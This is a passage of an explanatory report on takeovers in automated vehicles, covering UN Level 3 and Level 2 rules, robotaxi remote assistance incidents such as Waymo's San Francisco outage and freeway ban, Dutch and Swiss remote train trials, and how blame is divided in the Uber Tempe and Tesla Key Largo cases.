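The first version of the regulation, in force from January 2021, allowed automated driving only up to 60 km/h. Motorway traffic moves that slowly mostly in congestion, where a car stopping in its lane is unlikely to surprise other drivers. Stopping from 60 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 35 m, compared with 163 m from 130 km/h.

Germany proposed the higher limit in September 2020, before the original rules had taken effect. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, experts from Austria, China, France, Britain and several other countries broadly supported the proposal, while Switzerland opposed the speed. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the German proposals. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the change in June 2022, and it took effect in January 2023. Later supplements may have changed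 some of the detailed figures.

A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. The regulators evidently thought stopping in lane was acceptable in a traffic jam but wanted the car to have a better option in fast traffic.

### Stopping in a live lane

The car must choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most under the circumstances. That may be the hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane, or the lane the car is already in.

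A Level 3 car that stops in its motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. If a bend or a lorry hides it until a driver at 130 km/h is 100 m away, that driver has half a second to start braking at 8 m/s² to avoid hitting it. Level 2 cars may do no better, as the crash of the hands-free Ford in San Antonio showed, and stationary vehicles are the kind of obstacle their systems handle worst.

Moving to a slower lane takes a gap, and the gap has to be longer if the car has already slowed down. The regulation sets out how much a vehicle approaching from behind may have to brake. From those rules, the clear distance behind the car is

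distance = Δv × 0.4 s + Δv² / (2 × 3.7 m/s²) + v × 0.5 s

where v is the car's own speed and Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is going. The first term covers the other driver's reaction, the second the braking, and the third leaves a margin between the vehicles. If the sensors detect nothing behind, the car must assume that a vehicle is just out of range and speeding, at up to 160 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit.

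A Level 3 car still travelling at 130 km/h needs a gap of about 31 m behind it to change lanes. After three seconds of braking at 4 m/s², it has slowed to 87 km/h and needs 76 m, and at 60 km/h it needs 124 m. Braking before looking for a gap therefore makes the lane change harder and requires rear sensors with a longer range. The regulation does let the car move over sooner if the manoeuvre is no more critical than an ordinary lane change, or if the hard shoulder is about to end. In heavy traffic there may be no gap at any speed, and a bridge or a stretch of roadworks may have no shoulder.

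### When the fault is in the sensors or the computer

In the cases so far, the car was working properly and the problem was on the road. A failure inside the system is harder to handle, because the car has to keep control with whatever still works until the driver takes over.

The regulation distinguishes two degrees of failure, and a single failed sensor normally counts as the lesser. The car must then issue a takeover request at once and keep driving on its remaining sensors, so it needs several that overlap. Christoph Stiller, who researches automated driving at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, says in Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026) that practically every manufacturer fits cameras, radar and laser sensors from Level 3 upwards. He thinks cameras alone are not yet safe enough for a manufacturer to accept responsibility.

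After a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control computer, the power supply or the brakes, the car may start its minimal risk manoeuvre without the ten-second wait and brake harder than 4 m/s². It may also fall short of the regulation's other requirements, as long as it aims to make a safe handover possible. The regulation allows this for system failures because they should be very rare.

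The danger depends on which function fails. If the steering fails on a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, a car travelling at 130 km/h runs straight on, and after a distance s it has drifted s²/2R from its line, where R is the radius. With 0.9 m to spare on each side, it starts to leave the lane after 42 m, or 1.2 seconds. A driver who is reading takes more than two seconds on average just to make a first input, so a second computer and a second steering motor have to hold the lane while the driver gets ready.

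### How close is this to Level 4?

Critics of Level 3 argue that once a carmaker has built a car that drives itself, copes with failures, brakes in emergencies and finds a place to stop if nobody takes over, the company has done most of the work for Level 4 but has kept a human whose contribution is unreliable. Stiller agrees that the two levels are similarly demanding technically, but thinks they differ in how people use them.

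Drivers who are merely slow to respond almost always take over before the car stops itself. A car travelling at 130 km/h has stopped 19 seconds after the takeover request. Older drivers who were reading, the slowest group in the earlier calculation, would take longer than that in only about one in 16,000 requests. This estimate extrapolates a fitted curve well beyond the data, but it suggests that most complete stops would happen because the driver is asleep, ill or out of the seat and can't respond at all.

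The best reply to the critics is that a car that has to stop in a live lane or after a severe failure is safer with someone on board who can wake up and steer it to the shoulder. The regulation tries to ensure that the driver is available by requiring the car to detect at least two signs, such as blinking or head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the signs stop, the car warns the driver for up to 15 seconds and then issues a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep just after the last sign could therefore travel for 55 seconds before the manoeuvre starts and about 64 seconds, or a little over 2 km, before the car stops.

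However, this check also causes stops that a Level 4 car would never make. A Level 3 car has to halt when its driver dozes off, even if the road is clear and nothing is wrong. If it can't reach the shoulder, a working car ends up stationary in traffic. Level 3 rules make this unavoidable, because the carmaker has promised safety only when a person is ready to take over.

### Level 2 cars stop too

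*UN Regulation No 171*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), took effect in September 2024 and covers Level 2 systems. It makes the driver responsible throughout, so legally there is no handover. The car monitors the driver's hands, eyes or both, warns a driver who seems disengaged, and stops completely if the driver doesn't respond.

A Level 3 car stops in a minimal risk manoeuvre because it has reached a limit and nobody has taken over. A Level 2 car can make a similar stop, but it does so because its driver looks inattentive, and it may not have detected the hazard ahead. This kind of safeguard would not have helped in Philadelphia, where Ford's monitoring recorded the driver as looking at the road.

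The introduction to the regulation acknowledges that monitoring can't directly detect a wandering mind and that drivers are likely to supervise less as a system gets better. It also states that carmakers should avoid marketing terms that national authorities have judged misleading. These measures may reduce misuse, but they don't give the driver of a Level 2 car any more time to intervene.

### The rules adopted in 2026

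On 24 June 2026, the same United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, a category that starts at Level 3 and so excludes Level 2. The forum voted on identical texts under two treaties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one country can go on sale in the rest without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no such recognition.

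A forum official told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, gives the date as roughly one month after adoption. The January date is probably safer, since it comes from a named official.

Regulation 157 consists largely of numerical requirements that a car either meets or fails. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety argument, and monitoring after sale. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The drafters also changed a test table in the global regulation, replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" and setting the braking limit there at 4 m/s². The new term describes the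 state the car must reach, which suits a vehicle with no driver on board.

This approach can cover situations that no list of tests foresees, but it relies more on the carmaker's own evidence, including any claim about how quickly its customers take over. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules as a beginning but cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

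China helped draft the global text and has since published its own mandatory standard, due to take effect on 1 July 2027. The standard requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver can take over, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *工信部：对于L3级自动驾驶系统应具备驾驶人接管能力监测功能*. Carmakers must also tell buyers the car's level of automation, its limits, and when the driver's role changes, both in the manual and through channels such as a website or the car's screen. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says the domestic rules are to be more detailed than the global ones for Levels 3 and 4.

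Being able to take over requires more than the availability checked under Regulation 157. Blinking and head movement show that a person is awake, but not that they could make sense of the traffic within a few seconds. If attention takes up to a minute to recover from underload, as Young estimates, a camera could rate drivers as able to take over well before they were. Much will depend on how China tests the requirement.

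### Why carmakers are leaving Level 3

The carmakers that pioneered Level 3 backed away from it as the rules grew more permissive. By November 2026, Mercedes-Benz no longer offered it on the revised S-Class, and BMW had dropped it when it updated the 7 Series. Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025.

S&P Global attributes these decisions mainly to money and law. The German systems added €6,000 to €7,000 to the price and worked only in good weather on approved German motorways. Their top speed was 60 km/h until Mercedes raised its limit to 95. BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that demand was still too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if a viable business emerged. Stellantis was concerned about cost, limited customer interest and the complexity of proving the system safe. The manufacturer is also liable while a Level 3 system is driving,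 and the system can be used only in countries that have written Regulation 157 into national law, which few have done.

None of this is evidence that drivers failed to take over, so the withdrawals can't settle the argument about handovers. But handovers do add to the costs, because the backup sensors and computers are there partly to cover the seconds when nobody is ready to drive. The system also switches off often because its operating domain is narrow, and each time the owner, who has paid to look away, has to start driving again.

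Level 2 gives customers more for less money. BMW's current system allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, and Mercedes plans to introduce one gradually in Germany and the United States from the end of 2026. The shift from Level 3 to Level 2 makes commercial sense, but it may make takeovers worse. In the simulator study by Gallouin and colleagues, drivers who were playing a game and received a takeover request crashed less often than drivers who were supervising and received none. A buyer who moves from Level 3 to hands-free Level 2 goes from the first situation to something like the second, at higher speeds.

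Other carmakers, from China to North America, still say publicly that they intend to offer Level 3, but Ford, General Motors and Rivian are now extending hands-free Level 2 to more models. In China, cars with combined driver assistance make up 70% of new passenger car sales this year, according to the ministry figure cited in *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role* (Zhang, 2026). Those drivers still have to supervise, but the size of that market and the detailed Level 3 rules due in 2027 make China a likely place for a second attempt at Level 3. S&P Global expects better software and cheaper sensors to help future systems.

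### Why others went straight to Level 4

Waymo, Google's sister company, and a few American and Chinese competitors run driverless taxis instead. Level 3 would make little sense for them, because a passenger may be drunk, a child, or unable to drive, and the company would save no wages if it had to employ a driver. If Level 3 and driverless systems are about equally hard to build, keeping a human fallback would also save little engineering work.

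Skipping Level 3 also helps a developer who doubts that people can take over, because the safety case then doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time. But the vehicle must always be able to reach a safe state without a driver, which is easier in a city the company knows well than on any road a private owner might choose. A robotaxi that has stopped safely can also still be stuck, with nobody on board to move it.

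Even a private Level 4 car limited to motorways would have to ask its owner to take over at the exit, because owners want to drive all the way home. If the owner stays asleep, a Level 3 car stops, possibly in traffic, whereas the Level 4 car could drive on to the next service area and park.

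## Can a remote operator take over instead?

A driverless taxi that has stopped safely may still need a person to get it moving again, so the companies that run these taxis employ remote staff. Some only advise the vehicle (remote assistance), while others drive it themselves (remote driving). Both arrangements add delays that a driver in the vehicle doesn't face.

### From the vehicle's call to the operator's answer

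Remote assistance usually begins when the vehicle detects a situation it can't resolve alone. It sends a question with its camera images, and the call waits until an agent is free. The agent connects, interprets the images and sends back an answer, which the vehicle checks against its own sensor data before moving. The agent starts every call out of the loop because they haven't seen the situation develop.

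Waymo has said that its remote staff do not passively monitor the cars to see when they should step in, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The car has to request help, and it won't do so if it doesn't detect a problem.

When a remote driver is already connected, every steering correction is delayed by the time it takes the video to reach the screen, the driver to react and the command to travel back to the vehicle. A remote driver who is called only when the automation cannot continue must also wait for the connection and take in the scene.

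Some network delays are public because Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff in February 2026. The table uses figures from his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies gave one-way delays, and the table assumes the same delay in both directions, except for Motional, which reported each direction separately.

| Company | One-way delay | There and back | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
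|---|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, average | 100–140 ms | 0.20–0.28 s | 3–4 m | 6–8 m |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 0.30 s | 4 m | 8 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | 0.38 s | 5 m | 11 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 0.40 s | 6 m | 11 m |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | 0.50 s | 7 m | 14 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 0.67 s | 9 m | 19 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 1.00 s | 14 m | 28 m |

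Suppose a car at 100 km/h needs a remote operator to brake for it, and the operator is overseas with Waymo's average delay. The car travels 14 m while the signals are in transit. If the operator is already connected and reacts in 2.72 seconds, the average for drivers in a simulator, the car travels another 76 m before braking. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 96 m, so the car stops about 186 m after requesting help. The operator's reaction time accounts for most of the distance before braking. Ten seconds in a queue would add 278 m.

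In the motorway example, the driver was travelling at 130 km/h and had 2.4 seconds to start braking. A remote operator would lose half a second of that to network delay, leaving 1.9 seconds to connect, understand the scene and decide. Drivers who were already in the car took longer than that on average.

### A stopped car can wait, but a moving one can't

Remote assistance works best after the vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop, because a slow answer from the operator then prolongs the wait without bringing the vehicle closer to a collision.

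In two incidents in 2026, the car's own braking had to deal with the emergency, and remote staff helped only afterwards. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 27 km/h braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. In June, an empty Zoox car drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene, braked hard and stopped. A remote "tactician", Zoox's name for its assistance staff, then guided it back out in reverse, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

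An operator with plenty of time can still give the wrong answer. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that there was no crash.

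The car behaved correctly until a remote agent gave it bad advice. Every company had told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. His office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence or was looking at old images. Neither seems a good explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters when a bus is standing still with its stop arms out. The agent more probably misread the image, which a faster network wouldn't prevent.

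### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

Remote assistance saves labour only if each agent serves many vehicles. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. No company has disclosed how often its cars send help requests, so the following calculation uses invented but plausible rates.

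If each of the 3,000 cars requests help once an hour and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, 25 agents are busy on average. If the calls are independent, that number varies by about 5 (the square root of 25) in either direction, so 70 agents are ample.

Suppose something makes cars in one city ask for help after every three minutes of driving. Seventy agents can give 140 answers a minute, just enough for 490 such cars. With 800 cars, each gets an answer only every 5.7 minutes and stands still for 2.7 of them. Every further 100 cars adds about 43 seconds to each car's wait. Clearing the queue for 800 cars would take about 114 agents. Staffing that is enough on an ordinary day falls short here because one event causes all the calls, so they are no longer independent.

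A power cut can make many cars ask for help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

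Just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, so some cars stopped more than once. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some cars may have been stuck behind other traffic. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, or 4% of the stops. One ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and Waymo cars also obstructed firefighters at two fires.

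City dispatchers who needed cars moved also had to wait for help. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that they made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and that one of them waited 53 minutes.

Stopping was a reasonable choice for each car individually, but a bad one when hundreds did it on the same streets. Law scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in a comment for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the agents handle each car separately. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

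Waymo's explanation may be incomplete. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also took out mobile networks. A car without a signal can't reach an agent even if one is free, so hiring more agents wouldn't help. It is unclear how many of the stops had this cause.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage. Cars at dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its product director said (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is probably the right remedy for power cuts, but the next event to affect many cars at once may be one that nobody has prepared a message for, such as an earthquake or a faulty map.

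### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey's office also asked where the remote staff work, what licences they hold and how often they step in. All seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to answer the last question.

Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas. These agents, some of them in the Philippines, made up half of its remote workforce and needed a local driving licence but not an American one. No other company had a similar licence policy, though Motional employed a few people who couldn't get a licence because of a physical disability.

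Markey's office considers the distance a safety risk because signals take 250 milliseconds to reach Waymo's overseas staff and 150 to reach those at home. Waymo replied that network infrastructure matters more than distance. For a stopped car, an extra tenth of a second each way is trivial compared with the time an agent needs to look at the scene. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established such a limit for remote assistance. The licence question seems more important, because agents have to interpret things such as school bus signals, and the rules for these differ between countries.

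The report's conclusion mentions variation in "response times", but its figures cover only network delay. They leave out the wait for a free agent and the time the agent takes to decide, which is where San Francisco's delays arose. Aurora and Tesla gave no delay figures.

Tesla's silence matters more than Aurora's because Tesla's remote staff may drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles (16 km) an hour. At that speed, a car covers 2.2 m in half a second. That distance is tolerable when the car is edging out of a blocked lane, but it is enough to reach a pedestrian who steps out close to the bumper.

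### Waymo's removal from California's freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. On 5 November, three of them had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so officers could clear debris. The DMV called the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the US 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

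No published evidence shows that remote staff caused either incident or tried to stop it. The DMV's statement, as reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, cites repeated driving into construction zones and doesn't mention remote staff. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers blocked the car on Interstate 280 with their own vehicles, and that the highway patrol had not communicated with Waymo about it.

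Remote staff were, however, part of the safeguards that should have prevented a repeat. Waymo had recalled 3,871 vehicles after its cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April and the Bay Area in May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The remedy was mainly new software, but Waymo also enabled "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that had entered such a zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and less than five months later Waymo cars were again driving into freeway construction zones.

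Remote assistance, like the takeover request in a Level 3 car, depends on the automation detecting its own limits. A car won't call for help if it fails to recognise a construction zone, or if its software calculates with high confidence that it is avoiding something worse. Agents who wait for calls can't help in either case, and the car may already be among the workers by the time someone at Waymo notices.

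Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides in every city where it offered them. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so for now the fallback on freeways is again a person in the car.

### Rules for remote staff

California had set standards for remote staff that April. Remote drivers and remote assistants both need training, but drivers also need a dedicated permit, while assistants need only a valid driving licence. An earlier draft would have required permits for both, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It is unclear from the law firm's summary whether a foreign licence counts, which matters for half of Waymo's agents. The rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds for safety reasons, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears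 Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The November order looks like an early use of that power.

Germany also separates the two roles. Under its 2021 law on autonomous driving, a human "technical supervisor" can approve a manoeuvre that a driverless vehicle proposes, or deactivate the vehicle remotely. A separate regulation, in force since December 2025, allows remote driving on public roads for an initial five years.

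A stricter rule for remote drivers makes sense because their mistakes directly affect the vehicle. But the agent in the school bus case only answered a question, and the car still broke the law. Requiring a licence or permit also doesn't reduce the time cars wait for an agent. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued after the power cut that regulators should address how companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A limit on waiting times, tested with hundreds of simultaneous calls, would address delays more directly than a limit on the number of cars per agent.

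### Remote driving in Swiss and Dutch rail yards

Railways have tried remote driving where it is easiest, on slow trains without passengers. *Analyses of all data collected during the tests* (Albers, Braakman and de Ruiter, 2026) compares trials by the Swiss railway SBB and the Dutch railway NS. SBB's remote drivers moved trains around a yard. NS tested parking a train in a yard and bringing one to the station by remote control. It also ran trains at GoA4 with a remote control centre as backup, which is the closest of these tests to a takeover.

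In the Dutch trial, camera images usually reached the driver's screen after 150 to 200 milliseconds, with occasional peaks of 1.2 seconds when the network was busy. If the delay exceeded 2 seconds, the train stopped using its full service brake, the strongest ordinary braking. This was rare except when 17,500 people attended a music festival near the track. Crowds can therefore disrupt a remote driver's connection when the most people are near the railway.

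SBB aimed for a delay of at most 500 milliseconds but got 500 to 750. Its train cut traction after one second without a connection and braked after three. At 20 km/h, a typical yard speed, a train covers 17 m in those three seconds, and at 160 km/h it would cover 133 m. The researchers found that a varying delay was harder for drivers than a long one, presumably because people can learn to allow for a constant delay.

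SBB and the German Aerospace Center chose scenarios from real shunting work, including risky ones, and set pass/fail criteria. Observers then watched remote drivers perform them by day and by night. Neither railway had drivers do the same tasks from the cab, so the trials show that people could drive trains from a desk, but not whether they drove as well as they would have from the cab.

A remote operator might do better or worse than a driver in the cab. Someone at a desk doesn't feel the train vibrate, hears less of it, has a narrower view and can't get out to throw a manual switch. On the other hand, they can change the direction of travel without walking to the other end of the train, and extra cameras can show them things hidden from the cab. But on the Dutch train, the camera at the coupler had no wiper, so dirt could cover it.

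Albers and colleagues also estimated how much staff time remote driving would save on four yard movements in the Netherlands.

| Yard | Driver on board | Remote driver, plus a switch operator where needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groningen | 45.9 min | 12.4 min | 73% |
| Enschede | 19.5 min | 12.0 min | 38% |
| Lelystad, manual switches | 45.4 min | 29.4 min | 35% |
| Utrecht, manual switches | 26.4 min | 25.5 min | 3% |

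Nearly all of the saving at Groningen comes from avoiding the taxi ride back to the station, which takes 30 minutes after an eight-minute drive. The estimates assume that every other task takes as long from a desk as from the cab, which the trials did not measure. The estimates also leave out the time needed to rescue a train that stops in the yard after losing its connection.

Neither railway recorded how much of the time its system was usable. Albers and colleagues suggest a way to do so. In their example, a system counts as down if the delay stays above 500 milliseconds for more than five seconds. By that standard, the Swiss system would have been down for much of its trial. They recommend repeating the tests in rain, fog and snow, at busy stations and with more varied drivers, and comparing the results with driving from the cab. For the GoA4 runs, NS measured how accurately the train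 stopped and whether it recognised signals correctly. These measures don't show how quickly a remote driver could take over.

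## Who answers for a takeover that could not succeed?

It is fair to blame someone for a failed takeover only if they could have done better in the emergency or avoided an earlier choice that left them unable to act. This standard is hard to apply when the automation, its maker and the person in the seat each controlled part of what happened.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can protect a technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by deforming in a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control.

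One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Early headlines blamed human error.

Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the warning started again. The crew had more than four minutes, far longer than any driver gets, but the signals were misleading.

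Elish also criticises the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has by definition not malfunctioned, and only the pilot can be blamed. A carmaker could make the same argument about a car that issued its takeover request ten seconds in advance.

Elish's argument concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, not legal liability. It also doesn't prove any particular operator innocent, and she accepts that the Air France pilots could at first have recovered fairly easily. Not every failure produces a scapegoat. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time those accidents became public, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple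 zones mostly in the first days after a widely reported accident, when few facts are known.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

Telling a scapegoat from a careless operator requires an account of control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops one for the debate on autonomous weapons and then extends it to cars. It starts from the point that being present is not enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on influences the system but doesn't control it in a way that would justify blame.

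They set two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the facts and human reasons that matter in the situation. Uber's software in Tempe fails this condition because it had no provision for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Everyone involved would have wanted the car to stop for the woman in the road, but it did not.

The second, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. This person need not be in control at the moment of the accident. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. If somebody secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility traces to that person instead.

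Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to a pilot whose cockpit systems prevent him from avoiding a collision. He may be responsible if he skipped a check that would have revealed the problem. If he checked properly, responsibility shifts to the designers, who also have a duty to make such checks possible.

Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Engineers may know a system's limits but assume that the user will deal with them, while the user accepts responsibility but overestimates the system, so neither both understands the limits and accepts responsibility. The case of the Ford in San Antonio came close to this, because the owner's manual left out a limit that the engineers had designed in.

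### Two seconds, or ten seconds and a video

Suppose a Level 3 car issues a takeover request two seconds before it reaches an obstacle, and its driver, who was reading as the system allows, doesn't react in time. In the review by Liang and colleagues, the lognormal curve for older drivers who were reading puts about 95% of them above two seconds. Those drivers were under no time pressure, so the share would probably be lower in an emergency, but a standard that most people would fail is not a fair test of care. Blaming this driver would make her a moral crumple zone, a person held responsible for a failure she had little control over. Responsibility lies with whoever designed a car that could issue a request so late and could not stop itself.

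Now suppose the driver of a Level 3 car is watching a video and has ten seconds to take over. Watching the video is not a fault in itself. If he looks up and brakes after four seconds, he has done what the system asks of him. If he hears and understands the request but watches to the end of the scene, he is to blame, because he had the knowledge, ability and time to act. The car should still stop itself, so its maker may share responsibility for a crash.

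A driver in a Level 2 car has to watch the road throughout. If he was watching a video and could have seen the hazard for ten seconds, a warning two seconds before impact doesn't excuse him. His responsibility begins when he starts the video, much as a drunk driver's begins when he drinks.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a Level 2 driver tries to keep watch but loses attention after an hour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think designers must find out whether drivers are in practice "able and motivated" to do their part. If the evidence on underload is right, some drivers are unable to do it however motivated they are, and part of the responsibility belongs to whoever gave them the job.

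### The Uber operator

After the Tempe crash, only the operator faced criminal charges. Within days, according to Elish, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charging the operator. In March 2019, prosecutors announced that they saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

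The operator was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone instead of the road, but the accident investigators had also faulted Uber's supervision of its operators. Elish's concept fits the outcome better than it fits her conduct, since she deserved some of the blame but bore all of the criminal blame. Because of her plea, no jury weighed her share against the company's.

### The Florida verdict

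A civil jury can divide fault, as one in Miami did in August 2025 over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

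The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what the two sides agreed on before trial. McGee was in effect both of the drivers described above. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before impact. At that point the car was 46 m from the Chevrolet and needed 48 m to stop at 8 m/s², so even an instant reaction would not quite have prevented the crash. But McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet (305 m) if he had looked up. The car took 11 seconds to cover that distance, so he could have waited about 9 seconds before braking hard and still stopped in time.

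The driver had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and both sides agreed that a driver who was supervising the car could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The evidence against Tesla concerned what happened before those seconds. The owner's manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on this two-lane country road. In three months of owning the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the system locks out an inattentive driver. He often got round them by putting the car in park and then back into drive. The car detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but neither sounded a warning nor braked. Its collision warning was designed to monitor up to 525 feet (160 m) ahead, and a warning at that distance would have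 left him 4 seconds to start braking hard. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

McGee knew that he was responsible and that the car wouldn't stop in every situation, but he said he had believed it would stop for a parked car. Missy Cummings, an expert witness for the victims, thought that the stricter checks Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended him from Autopilot by the day of the crash. She conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot.

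The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, which implies a total of nearly $130 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that McGee had settled separately and that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026).

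Tesla has appealed, and the case was still before the federal appeals court for the region in November 2026. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car, according to Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. The victims' side replied that McGee, the driver, had been misled about Autopilot's safety. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $127 million.

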